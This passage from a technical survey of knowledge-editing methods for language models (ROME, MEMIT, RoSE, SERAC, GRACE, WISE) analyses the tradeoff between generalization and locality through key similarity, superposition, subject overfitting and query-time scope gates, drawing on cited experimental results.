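Raising the paraphrase's share to 1 requires adding a component in the second coordinate. The Louvre's key also has a component there, so its share rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Adding a component in the third coordinate can cancel this unwanted change without affecting the request or the paraphrase, since neither has a component there. But Notre-Dame's key does, so it receives a change slightly larger than the tower's, in the opposite direction.

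The norm measures this side effect because whitened keys vary equally in all directions, which makes the average squared disturbance across the stored keys proportional to the squared norm. Protecting the Louvre in this way makes the average squared disturbance 2.4 times as large as under the plain update.

No update in this example can make the requested edit, carry it over to the paraphrase, and leave both neighbours unchanged. The request and the paraphrase fix the first two coordinates at 1 and 0.5, and Notre-Dame fixes the third at 0, which gives the Louvre a share of 0.75. An update that leaves both neighbours exactly unchanged pushes the paraphrase slightly the wrong way. Generalization and locality therefore conflict for these four keys, whatever linear change a method makes to this matrix.

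The cost of separating two keys depends on how close they are. If an update $\Delta W$ gives the full value change to $k_s$ and nothing to $k_n$, it must turn the difference between them into $\delta$. Therefore

$$\Delta W(k_s - k_n) = \delta, \qquad \|\Delta W\| \ge \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|k_s - k_n\|}.$$

If two keys of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, they are a distance of 1 apart, and the bound is no higher than the plain update's norm. At a cosine of 0.95, the norm must be at least 3.2 times the value change, and at 0.99 at least 7.1 times. If the keys are identical, no change to this matrix can make it return different values for them.

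### How similar real keys are

Three papers compare the keys produced by different versions of a prompt. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) rewrites facts about a subject as questions and as instructions, then compares the subject's keys. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the keys from original and rephrased prompts at different layers. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests renaming the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", and putting 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt.

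| Keys compared | Model | Measure | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject in a statement, question or instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | Plain cosine | 0.88 to 0.92 | Liu, Si and colleagues |
| Same subject in a rephrased prompt | GPT-J | Plain cosine | 0.80 at layer 5, 0.50 at layer 25 | He and colleagues |
| Same subject after unrelated text | Llama-2-7B | Whitened | 0.2 to 0.9 | Yan and colleagues |
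| Same subject under another name | Llama-2-7B | Whitened | Generally below 0.4 | Yan and colleagues |
| Different subjects, on average | Qwen2.5-7B | Plain cosine | About 0.04 | Liu, Si and colleagues |
| iPhone 11 and iPhone 16 | Qwen2.5-7B | Plain cosine | About 0.5 | Liu, Si and colleagues |

Plain and whitened similarities aren't directly comparable, but the table suggests that rewording a question is much less of a problem than renaming its subject. That fits the failures on nicknames and descriptions such as "the founder of Amazon".

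The drop across layers in GPT-J coincides with a drop in generalization. When He and colleagues used ROME at layer 5 to edit the first fact needed for a two-step question, the model correctly answered 92.5% of rephrased questions about that fact, compared with 31.7% when they edited at layer 20. They think the drifting keys are part of the reason. Another possible reason is that attention has already copied the old fact to the end of the prompt by layer 20.

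Moving the edit to a later layer didn't improve locality either. On 100 CounterFact records, the paraphrase score fell from 99.5% at layer 5 to 73.0% at layer 20, and the neighbourhood score fell from 76.3% to 65.6%. A comparison across layers would therefore show generalization and locality improving together.

Whitening may make edits less robust to rewording. $C^{-1}$ magnifies directions in which keys rarely vary, so it can turn a small difference between two phrasings into a large one. Liu, Si and colleagues call this the covariance trap. They edited several facts about each subject at once and measured how much the output of the weight change differed between the original wording and other forms. The average difference was 26.1 with $C$ in the formula and 17.4 with the identity matrix in its place.

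Their method, RoSE, makes that replacement and also computes each new value from eight different wordings. On Qwen2.5-7B, with questions phrased as instructions, it scored 63.8% on paraphrases, versus 52.8% for the strongest existing method they tested. Locality fell only from 63.8% to 63.3%. They conclude that $C$ is redundant because different subjects already have nearly orthogonal keys. But their locality test uses unrelated facts, for which low average similarity is most reassuring and damage is hardest to detect.

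The average can hide individual failures. After an edit stating that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, the model also connected the release of the iPhone 11 with Musk and Tesla, both with RoSE and with a method that keeps $C$. This is a single hand-picked example. The failure occurred because neither method was constrained to preserve the iPhone 11 fact, and the geometry didn't make it inevitable. For two keys of equal length with a cosine of 0.5, the smallest update that changes one and leaves the other alone is only about 15% larger than the plain update.

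Yan and colleagues looked for such collisions by searching about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys closest to each CounterFact subject. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended with "Kobe". A search that large finds the most extreme cases, so it doesn't show how often an edit would affect an ordinary question.

### Superposition

Keys overlap partly because a space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. A network that represents more than $d$ things has to use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Hu and colleagues point out that if all whitened keys were orthogonal, every interference share would be zero and an edit would disturb nothing else. But the edit would also fail on any paraphrase with a different key, so zero overlap would be ideal only for locality.

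They computed $p$ for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects, in 11 models with up to 13 billion weights. Every layer of every model had overlaps. Most shares were close to zero, but a few were large. An edit may therefore do little harm on average but still overwrite a particular subject.

In the first layer of GPT-J, the share between the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00. According to Hu and colleagues, an edit there that changed one writer's native language to French would do the same for the other. They take such overlaps as a sign that the subjects are related, but they found the same share between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". A simpler explanation is that the names in each pair end the same way. The key comes from the subject's last token, and the first layer has mixed in little of the rest of the name. ROME and MEMIT edit later layers, where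 this problem should be smaller.

Superposition appears to weaken as models grow. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, larger models had shares more tightly concentrated around zero. The evidence is mostly kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Kurtosis doesn't measure scale, so halving every share would leave it unchanged. Llama-2 models also had lower kurtosis than some smaller models from the other two families. The pairwise plots did become visibly cleaner with size, so the trend is plausible, but it doesn't show how much less damage an edit would do in a much larger model.

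### An impossibility theorem and its edit budget

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), presents an impossibility theorem based on superposition. According to the theorem, perfect locality and perfect generalization can't both hold when a model stores more facts than its keys have dimensions.

The central idea holds if the keys to be preserved span the space, so that every possible key is a weighted sum of them. A linear change that preserves the output for each of these keys also preserves the output for every weighted sum of them, so the change must be zero. In the worked example, protecting a key at (0, 1, 0) as well as the Louvre and Notre-Dame keys would make any edit impossible. Having more keys than dimensions doesn't guarantee that they span the space, because they could all lie in a smaller subspace.

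The theorem's name is misleading. Its definition of perfect generalization requires only that the edited key get its new value, which is reliability. The proof doesn't involve paraphrases, so the tradeoff it establishes is between reliability and locality. Requiring paraphrases to change too would only add constraints.

Guo also gives a minimum size for the damage. With $d$ dimensions, $\alpha$ stored keys per dimension and a constant $c$ that limits how much keys overlap, the average disturbance to the other values is supposed to be at least

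$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\|\delta\|.$$

The proof doesn't establish this, because it assumes that overlaps are at most $c/\sqrt{d}$, which doesn't guarantee that they are large enough to do damage. Five keys in three dimensions give a counterexample. The edited key is at (0, 0, 1), and the other four lie in the plane at right angles to it, spaced 45 degrees apart. These keys satisfy the assumption with $c \approx 1.22$, and the formula then requires an average disturbance of at least 28% of the value change, but the plain update doesn't disturb any of the other four keys.

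Another step in the proof adds a correction that cancels as much of the leak as possible. It assumes that the leak stays the same for keys the correction can't fully protect, but the correction changes their leaks too. For keys pointing in random directions, a least-squares calculation gives a minimum root-mean-square disturbance of about $\sqrt{(1 - 1/\alpha)/d}$ times the value change. With the thesis's figures for Llama-2-7B, $d = 4{,}096$ and $\alpha = 2.1$, that is 1.1%, compared with 0.9% from the thesis's formula. The size given in the thesis is therefore reasonable for random keys, although the proof doesn't support it in general.

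From this result Guo derives a budget for the number of edits a model can take:

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of a typical value change and $\tau$ is the total disturbance the model can tolerate. For Llama-2-7B the formula gives 12.8 edits, after which the thesis recommends retraining.

This calculation adds up the leaks as if they all pointed in the same direction. But the proof also shows that the variance of their total grows in proportion to the number of edits, so the total's typical size grows only with the square root of that number. On that basis, the same figures allow about 85 edits, and the number allowed grows with $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$.

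The choice of $d$ is also a problem. The thesis sets $d$ to 4,096, the width of the model's main vectors, so its value of $\alpha$ implies about 8,600 stored keys. But the keys entering the matrix that ROME edits in Llama-2-7B have 11,008 dimensions, and 8,600 keys can't span that space. Real text surely produces many more than 8,600 distinct keys, so exact locality may still be impossible, but the thesis's numbers don't show that it is.

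The experiments support the budget better than the proof does. Llama-2-7B still correctly answered 90.8% of trivia questions it had previously known after 10 ROME edits, and 84.1% after 15. Guo chose $\tau$ to match the point where such losses become measurable, so some of this agreement is built in. Predictions for several other models were also within about one edit of the observed limit, which is stronger evidence. The MEMIT results are inconsistent, with accuracy reported as above 90% until about 25 edits in the text but as 83.7% at that point in the table.

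Thirteen edits is not a limit on weight editing in general. In the comparison by Liu, Xu and colleagues, MEMIT made 2,000 edits at once to a Llama model of the same width, and nearly all succeeded with only moderate damage to neighbouring subjects. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports 10,000 simultaneous zsRE edits to GPT-J, with 96.7% accuracy on the requests and 89.7% on paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. That test misses mild damage, but it can detect a collapse, since accuracy fell to 0.9% when ROME made the same edits one at a time.

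A batch has an advantage because MEMIT solves for all the edits together and can account for overlaps between their keys. When edits are made one after another, each disturbs the facts inserted before it, and Hu and colleagues show that the earliest edits accumulate the most interference. The thesis allows a larger budget for higher-rank updates, which act in more independent directions. A batch of 2,000 edits can have a rank of 2,000, so its success doesn't contradict the formula, but this also means the formula places almost no limit on batches.

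### Ways around the limit

The spanning argument applies when an edit makes a linear change to one matrix and must preserve every stored value exactly. Relaxing any of these conditions leaves more room for the edit.

If the stored keys have almost no component in some directions, an update confined to those directions does little damage to the stored facts. AlphaEdit confines its updates this way, using null-space projection. The edit then reaches a paraphrase only if the paraphrase's key has a similar component in those directions.

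Spreading an edit over several layers can also help. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. The first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each contributes about the same amount. If we ignore the processing between layers, the total share of the edit that reaches another subject is the average of its shares in the six layers. Accidental overlaps that differ in sign will partly cancel, but the overlaps won't cancel for a neighbour that resembles the edited subject in every layer.

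Copying the full edit into several layers has the opposite effect, because the leaks add up. He et al. used ROME to put the same fact into six layers of GPT-J. Compared with editing layer 5 alone, this raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, but it lowered the neighbourhood score from 76.3% to 17.0% and made the generated text much more repetitive. Generalization does trade off against locality here, though the trade-off comes from making the edit several times stronger.

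A model can also keep its answers when its stored values change. To answer "Paris" for the Louvre, it only has to score Paris above every other answer, and a small leak may not change that. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) uses the same criterion to define successful recall in a linear memory. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) finds that, with random keys and values, the largest number $N$ of facts such a memory can hold satisfies $N \log N = d^2/2$. For $d = 4{,}096$ that is around 630,000 facts, although only 4,096 keys can be mutually orthogonal. These results concern a memory built from scratch, so they don't show that a small edit to an existing model can produce weights that still recall every fact.

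The same tolerance helps generalization. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, ROME gave the new answer for about 61% of renamed subjects, even though their key similarity was generally below 0.4. A paraphrase evidently needs only part of the value change, enough to make the new answer more likely than the old one.

Yan and colleagues describe this limit with two thresholds. Every paraphrase's similarity to the edited key must be above one threshold, and every unrelated input's similarity must be below the other. They derive these thresholds using only the most direct path from the edited layer to the answer. As the inserted value gets larger, both thresholds fall by the same proportion, so the edit reaches less similar paraphrases but also less similar unrelated inputs.

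On this account, if every paraphrase is closer to the edited key than every neighbour is, some strength of edit could change the paraphrases' answers and leave the neighbours' answers alone. In the worked example, the plain update's shares of 0.6 for the paraphrase and 0.5 for the neighbour would be good enough if an answer changed at 0.55. Judging by the measured keys, this often works for a reworded question, whose key stays close to the original. It is less likely to work for a renamed subject, whose key can be further from the edited key than that of a similar subject, such as another iPhone.

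Changing the keys can correct the order. Yan and colleagues trained a small adapter that moves the keys of a subject's alternative names towards the edited key. A nonlinear gate controls whether the adapter is applied to each token, so most other keys stay where they were. With ROME on Llama-2-7B, success on alternative names rose from 61.0% to 88.0% for names used to train the adapter and from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones. Locality fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. They tested only one edit at a time, so the result doesn't show how well the gates would work with thousands of edits in one model.

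## Why edits spread to other facts about the same subject

How far an edit spreads to a neighbouring subject depends on how much the two subjects' keys overlap. Two questions about the same subject, however, can have exactly the same key, so changing the Eiffel Tower's city can affect the model's answer about its completion date just as strongly as its answer about the city. The usual result is subject overfitting, in which the edited model gives the new answer whenever the subject appears, whatever the question.

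### One key for every question

In a left-to-right language model, the vector for each token depends only on that token and those before it. ROME and MEMIT take the key at the subject's last token. The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was completed in" differ only after the word "Tower", so they have the same key.

In "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?", part of the relation comes before the subject, so the subject's key can differ between the two questions. The difference is probably small, since a subject's key stays very similar when a statement is rephrased as a question or an instruction. ROME also averages the key over random preceding texts, which makes the edited key less sensitive to a question word at the start.

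An edit could in principle change the tower's city and keep its date, even though the two prompts share a key. The unedited model completes one with "Paris" and the other with "1889" because the value carries many facts about the tower, and attention in later layers selects the one that fits the question. But ROME and MEMIT search for a value that makes the model produce "Rome" after the edit request, and that search doesn't constrain the date. ROME also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", which protects the fact that it is a tower but not its other attributes.

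Ye and colleagues describe the resulting edit as ambiguous because the rule "the Eiffel Tower's location is Rome" and the cruder rule "when the Eiffel Tower appears, output Rome" satisfy the edit request equally well.

### How often the new answer intrudes

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVOKE, a benchmark that measures such errors. One of its edits changes the birthplace of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The edited model should still complete the same-subject prompt "The profession of Spike Hughes is" with "musician", and the same-relation prompt "Max Mosley originates from" with "London". The model overfits on a prompt if it gives the new object, Philadelphia, a higher probability than the right answer.

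Ye and colleagues ran these tests on three recent chat models, making one edit at a time. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model overfitted.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, same subject | Llama-3.1-8B, other subject | Mistral-7B, same subject | Mistral-7B, other subject | Qwen3.5-9B, same subject | Qwen3.5-9B, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.2% | 10.4% | 2.4% | 16.2% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
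| ROME | 57.4% | 15.5% | 50.9% | 19.4% | 67.3% | 18.4% |
| MEMIT | 72.9% | 18.3% | 70.3% | 21.2% | 75.3% | 18.6% |
| MEND | 26.0% | 60.1% | 24.0% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 84.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.2% | 92.2% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 91.7% | 93.1% |

MEMIT raised the rate by 68 to 71 points for the same subject but by only 5 to 8 points for other subjects with the same relation. MEND showed the opposite pattern, and fine-tuning overfitted on nearly everything. Subject overfitting therefore depends on how a method changes the weights. Relative to other damage, it is strongest in the two methods that tie the edit to the subject's last token.

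These rates compare only two answers, so a model that gives "Philadelphia" a higher probability than "musician" might still output something else. In tests of GPT-J by Zhang and colleagues, though, the new object's average probability on same-subject prompts rose from 0.6% before editing to 33.5% with MEMIT and 54.2% with ROME.

CounterFact's standard scores don't detect when an edit spreads to other facts about the same subject. A model that produced "Rome" after every mention of the Eiffel Tower would get full marks on the edit request and its paraphrases, and would lose no marks on questions about other subjects, such as the Louvre. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* that an editor can score well by recognizing the subject and ignoring the relation. This may explain part of ROME's near-perfect paraphrase score.

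### Too much attention to the subject

Wang, Tang and colleagues looked for where in the model the wrong answer arises. They edited one fact at a time, drawing from a set of 1,683. In the Relation test, they asked the model about another attribute of the edited subject, such as the tower's colour after an edit that moves it to New York. In the Distract Neighborhood test, they stated the edit and then asked about a neighbouring subject, as in CounterFact+.

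| GPT-J | Relation | Distract Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer beats new object, unedited | 79.7% | 62.0% |
| Right answer beats new object, after ROME | 11.9% | 30.4% |
| Average probability of right answer, after ROME | 3.3% | 10.5% |
| Average probability of new object, after ROME | 48.4% | 24.9% |

They then copied the outputs of particular layers from the edited model into the unedited one to see which ones reproduced the damage. On the Distract Neighborhood test, the whole edit lowered the right answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Copying six layers of MLP outputs lowered it by up to 4.59 points, as expected, since ROME edits an MLP. But copying six layers of attention outputs also lowered it by up to 3.74 points, even though ROME doesn't change the attention weights.

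When the model predicts the next word, each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) divides its attention among the earlier tokens. After an edit, some heads give far more attention to the subject's last token. The size of this shift correlated with the new object's probability at 0.55 on one test and 0.53 on the other. Restoring the original division of attention in ten consecutive layers cut that probability by 54% on one test and 90% on the other, so the shift is a cause of the error. The edited value carries "New York" and also leads later layers to read more from the tower's last token.

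Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR) adds a penalty to the search for the new value. The penalty applies only to attention heads that attend to the subject's last token more than any head in the same layer did before the edit. Penalizing every head worked less well for both the edit and locality.

With SADR, ROME's score on the Relation test rose from 11.9% to 27.8% on GPT-J and from 29.4% to 47.7% on Llama-3-8B. Its paraphrase score fell by about 3 points on each model, a small loss of generalization for a useful gain in locality. Most of the damage from editing remains, however, since the unedited models score 79.7% and 92.7% on the Relation test.

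### Reading the key after the relation

If edits spread because the model hasn't processed the relation yet, an editor could take the key from a later token. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Relation Also Knows*. They repeated Meng and colleagues' noise experiment but added the noise to the relation's words instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an internal output at the relation's last token raised the right answer's probability by an average of 2.23 percentage points, compared with at most 0.06 points at any other position.

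The RETS editor changes an MLP in a middle-to-late layer, using the key at the relation's last token, which is "in" for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". By then, attention has brought in information about the tower, so the key can reflect both the subject and the relation.

However, "The Louvre is in" ends with the same words, so its key there resembles the tower's. RETS therefore adds a subject constraint, which penalizes changes to the values for a sample of prompts about other subjects. These were the scores on GPT-J:

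| Method | Paraphrases | Other attributes of the subject | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.0% | 48.5% | 79.4% |
| RETS without the subject constraint | 82.0% | 90.7% | 23.7% |
| RETS | 74.2% | 83.3% | 65.5% |

Moving the edit to a later token mostly exchanged one kind of locality for another. The subject constraint recovered much of the loss on neighbouring subjects, but RETS still did worse on them than ROME and lost almost 25 points on paraphrases. A paraphrase often ends with different words, which probably gives it a different key at the edited position. The generated text also became more repetitive.

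In one example, an edit to GPT-2 XL made Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese. With ROME, the edited model then gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua, while with RETS it still gave FC Barcelona. ROME would have scored higher than RETS on a locality test that covered only neighbouring subjects, but lower on one that covered only other attributes of the same subject.

### Several edits to one subject

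People often want to change more than one fact about the same subject, such as a footballer's club and place of residence. MEMIT uses the same key for these edits, so one matrix has to return several different values for the same input. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) calls this a key collision.

MEMIT's formula shows what happens instead. Suppose a batch contains $m$ edits with the same key $k_e$, and their intended value changes average $\bar{r}$. With $a = k_e^T C_0^{-1} k_e$ as before, the change that one edited layer writes at that key is

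$$\Delta k_e = \frac{ma}{1 + ma}\,\bar{r}.$$

The matrix returns roughly the average of the requested changes. If $a = 4$, a single edit produces 80% of its intended change. With two edits, the matrix returns a mix containing 44% of each intended change. With ten, the mix contains less than 10% of each.

The experiments by Dong and colleagues fit this. When every edit in a batch concerned the same person, MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with two edits and was below 50% by ten. When each edit concerned a different subject, batch size made almost no difference.

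MEMIT-Merge groups the edits by subject and searches for one value that serves the whole group:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v(o_j \mid s, r_j).$$

Here $P_v$ is the model's probability when the value at subject $s$ is $v$, and $o_j$ is the new object for relation $r_j$. Dong and colleagues tested it on an extreme case, 100 made-up facts about a man named John Smith. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded.

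| Model | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

With one value at "Smith", Llama gave the requested answers to 71 different prompts, so answers can still vary a good deal with the relation when prompts share a key. For a single edit, the same search could in principle include facts that should stay the same, such as the tower's completion date.

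MEMIT's locality on Llama was 98% for the John Smith edits but 82% when the subjects were different. Dong and colleagues say the first figure is higher because most of the edits failed. That can't be the whole explanation, because MEMIT-Merge also scored 98%, and nearly twice as many of its edits succeeded. A more likely reason is that 100 edits with the same key change the matrix in only one direction, so they disturb other subjects less than 100 edits with different keys do.

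CounterFact averages only 1.1 edits per subject, so it could hardly have revealed interference between edits to the same subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) introduced S2RKE, a benchmark with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. They found that making the edits one after another doesn't avoid the interference, since a later edit to a subject damages the earlier ones. Of the six methods they tested, ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET were affected most. The others, including fine-tuning and MEND, lost little, but they were less effective to begin with. In a preliminary test on GPT-J, making more edits per subject lowered the scores on requests and paraphrases but left the neighbourhood score unchanged.

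Even a merged value can be fragile. Liu, Si and colleagues added random noise to the values found for S2RKE edits and measured how much the model could tolerate before it stopped reliably giving the new answers. The average limit was 92.9 for a single fact and 23.3 for several facts about one subject. Rewording a prompt shifted the value by 26.1 on average, which exceeds the second limit. They conclude that this is why merged edits fail on questions and instructions. The comparison gives that explanation some support, but rewording doesn't push a value in a random direction as noise does, so the same limit may not apply.

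One explanation for the fragility is that the facts conflict, based on the finding that the gradients for different relations are nearly at right angles. This is weak evidence, because a small step along one of these gradients barely affects the other fact, whereas conflicting facts would have opposing gradients. Even without conflict, a value that has to satisfy more requirements will usually have less room to move.

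Their method RoSE, which uses several wordings of each fact, does better. When the test questions were phrased as instructions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 86.7% of the edit requests correctly after editing with RoSE, compared with 75.5% with MEMIT-Merge and 50.5% with MEMIT. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 87.3%, 75.1% and 35.9%. RoSE needs all the edits to a subject at once, so it doesn't suit facts that arrive one by one. The results also don't show whether the subject's unedited attributes stayed the same.

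### An inherited learning rate

Part of the overfitting seems to come from how the methods search for a value. Zhang and colleagues designed a remedy called Learn the Inference (LTI), which can be added to ROME or MEMIT. They give an unedited model the new fact in its prompt and observe how the model uses it. Then, while searching for the edited value, they penalize departures from that behaviour at three stages of recall.

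LTI reduced overfitting on GPT-J, but overfitting still occurred on about 70% of same-subject prompts. The right answer was more probable than the new object on 80.4% of these prompts before editing, 17.7% after MEMIT and 29.9% after MEMIT-LTI.

Ye and colleagues did better than MEMIT-LTI with a much simpler change. ROME and MEMIT find the new value by gradient descent, starting from the subject's existing vector and moving it in steps that make "Rome" more probable. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, is usually 0.5. Later methods, including PMET, AlphaEdit and MEMIT-LTI, adopted the same setting.

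At that rate, the search tends to produce vectors far longer than those the model normally has at the subject's last token. The code shortens any vector that exceeds a limit, but the shortened vectors are still well above the normal range. The usual measures don't detect this problem, because the search converges quickly and the edit succeeds. When Ye and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01 and raised the maximum number of steps from 25 to 100, the vectors' lengths matched those in the unedited model.

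On Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT with the lower rate beat MEMIT-LTI on edit success and on all four of EVOKE's overfitting tests. These are the same-subject test, the same-relation test, one with prompts that begin by stating the edit, and one with questions that need a second fact. The two versions of MEMIT use the same keys, so the improvement must come from the values.

One plausible reason is that a very large change outweighs the information the vector already held about the subject. Shortening the vector afterwards shrinks the old and new information alike, so the completion date stays just as hard to read. Such vectors might also draw the excess attention that Wang, Tang and colleagues observed, though neither paper tests that link.

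Lowering the learning rate can reduce edit success. When Wang, Tang and colleagues varied ROME's learning rate, number of steps and penalty strength on GPT-J, they found a tradeoff between edit success and locality. Ye and colleagues may have avoided that loss by using more steps, since a lower learning rate takes longer to reach a value that works.

MEMIT-LTI is also a weak baseline if LTI leaves as much overfitting on Llama as it did on GPT-J. The comparison shows that some subject overfitting is avoidable, but not that the lower rate removes most of it. It also measured edit success only on the edit requests themselves, so it is unclear whether the gain in locality came with lower success on paraphrases.

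## Deciding at query time whether an edit applies

In ROME and MEMIT, the overlap between keys determines how far an edit spreads. Methods such as SERAC leave the base model intact and use a scope gate to determine explicitly, for each query, whether a stored edit applies. Singh points out that every method that pairs a frozen model with external corrections makes this same decision, under different names. When the gate selects no edit, the answer is exactly the base model's, so locality depends entirely on which queries trigger an edit. Generalization depends on that too, and on how the edit is then used.

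### Three early gates

SERAC stores each edit as text, for example the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" with the answer "Rome". Let $g(z, x)$ be the scope classifier's estimate of the probability that edit $z$ governs query $x$, and let $z^*$ be the stored edit with the highest estimate. The output is

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5, \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

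$f$ is the base model and $h$ is the separate answering model, which takes the edit and the query together as input. The classifier learns from edit-query pairs labelled in scope or out of scope, and $h$ learns separately to answer the in-scope queries.

The faster version of the classifier turns the edit and the query into two vectors and treats minus the squared distance between them as the log-probability that the edit applies. With a cut-off of 0.5, an edit applies to any query whose vector is within about 0.83 of its own (a squared distance of at most ln 2). A slower version processes the two texts together, so it can compare them word by word.

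Because the classifier and the answering model are separate, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* could measure their errors separately. On QA-hard, the classifier recognized 98.5% of easy in-scope inputs but 85.5% of hard ones, while the answering model got 99.6% of the easy inputs and 98.7% of the hard ones right. The classifier therefore caused most of the failures on hard inputs. On a fact-checking task, it rejected 99.3% of randomly chosen claims but only 70.6% of the out-of-scope claims that resembled the edit.

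A good gate isn't enough by itself, though. When the researchers kept the gate but had the base model answer with the edit in its prompt, success on QA-hard was 27.8%, compared with 91.3% for the full system. About 3% of out-of-scope answers changed in both cases.

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, designed a gate for lifelong editing, in which edits arrive one after another while the model is in use. GRACE adds a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model processed the edit request, and the value replaces the layer's output to produce the new answer. For a new query, GRACE finds the key nearest to the layer's input and uses its value if the distance is smaller than that key's radius. Otherwise the layer works as usual.

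GRACE adjusts the radii as edits arrive. Suppose the starting radius is 1 and the codebook has a single entry, whose answer is "Rome". An edit more than 2 away from it gets its own entry. If an edit lands 1.5 away and its answer is also "Rome", GRACE expands the radius to 2. If its answer is "Berlin", GRACE splits the space between them, giving each entry a radius of 0.75. This rule keeps the codebook small, and 137 entries were enough for 1,000 zsRE edits to a small T5 model. But GRACE compares only the answers of nearby edits, so an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome could widen the tower entry's radius as if it were a paraphrase of the tower edit.

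Hartvigsen and colleagues note that a larger starting radius makes edits generalize more but also interfere more with unrelated inputs. In later tests of GRACE on Llama-2-7B, *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 100% locality and 36% generalization after a single zsRE edit, but the unedited model already scored 36% on that dataset. After 1,000 edits, generalization was 8%. If GRACE had simply not applied its edits to the paraphrases, the score would have stayed near the unedited model's, so some paraphrases may have matched the wrong entry. Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that the vectors GRACE compares represent meaning poorly in models of this kind.

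Their own method, WISE, copies the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP and trains the copy $W'$ on the edits. For each query, it computes

$$s(x) = \|(W' - W)\,k(x)\|,$$

where $k(x)$ is the vector entering the matrix. The score is the size of the change that the edits would make to the layer's output. If it exceeds the smallest score recorded for any edit request, the query goes through the copy, and otherwise it goes through the original. For a single ROME edit, this score would be the size of the interference share times the length of the value change. WISE thus replaces a partial leak with a choice between the whole edit and none of it.

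WISE's training penalizes low scores on edit requests and high scores on irrelevant text, to keep the two sets of scores apart. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B, WISE reached 77% reliability, 72% generalization and 100% locality. Without the penalty, it reached 84%, 79% and 72%. The penalty therefore raised locality by 28 points and lowered reliability and generalization by 7 points each.

Wang, Li and colleagues say that WISE overcomes an "impossible triangle" of reliability, generalization and locality. The scores behind this claim are now mostly of historical interest. The locality test was also easy, because its questions came from a general question-answering dataset and were unrelated to the edits. In the 2026 comparison of ten editors, WISE failed to make most of its CounterFact edits.

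### What a threshold can and can't separate

SERAC, GRACE and WISE compare different things, but each checks a number against a threshold. As an invented example, suppose a gate gives every query a similarity score and opens when the score is above a threshold. Scores for each kind of query are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean is 0.8 for paraphrases, 0.6 for hard neighbours such as "Where is the Louvre?", and 0.2 for random questions. The gate should open only for paraphrases.

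| Threshold | Paraphrases right | Hard neighbours right | Random questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 15.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 97.7% | 50.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 84.1% | 84.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 50.0% | 97.7% | Over 99.9% |

With a gate, the tradeoff between generalization and locality becomes a tradeoff between two kinds of classification error, and moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. A tester who used only random questions would choose a threshold of 0.5, report over 99% on both generalization and locality, and miss that the gate opens for five out of six hard neighbours.

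A more accurate score can reduce errors on both paraphrases and hard neighbours, which changing the threshold can't do. If the standard deviation were 0.05, a threshold of 0.7 would be right on 97.7% of each. SERAC's slower classifier achieved something like this by reading the two texts together. On QA-hard, it raised edit success from 92.1% to 98.3% and cut the share of changed out-of-scope answers from 2.9% to 0.9%. On fact-checking, success rose from 79.2% to 83.1% and the share of changed answers fell from 24.7% to 7.4%. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* suggests this is because separate vectors can hardly capture the difference between a claim of 105,000 deaths and one of 111,000.

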